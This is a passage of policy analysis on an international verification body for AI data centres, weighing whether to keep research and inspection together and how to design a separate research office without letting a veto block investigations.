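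There are good reasons to keep research and inspection together. Researchers who never inspect may design tools that fail in a working data centre, and inspectors notice evasions that nobody in a laboratory would think of. Scher and colleagues give their technical body both jobs. A separate research office would also depend on volunteers, whose data centres might be easier to check than those of a government with something to hide. Regular staff exchanges would help, but only until the inspectorate lapsed.

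A government could also accuse the research office of continuing inspections under another name. The office's task list should therefore bar it from judging whether a state has complied and from entering a site without the owner's consent. Nobody could then investigate a suspected violation until members restored the inspectors' powers. A veto holder might accept the split to prevent such investigations, so members should not give anyone a veto over restoring those powers.
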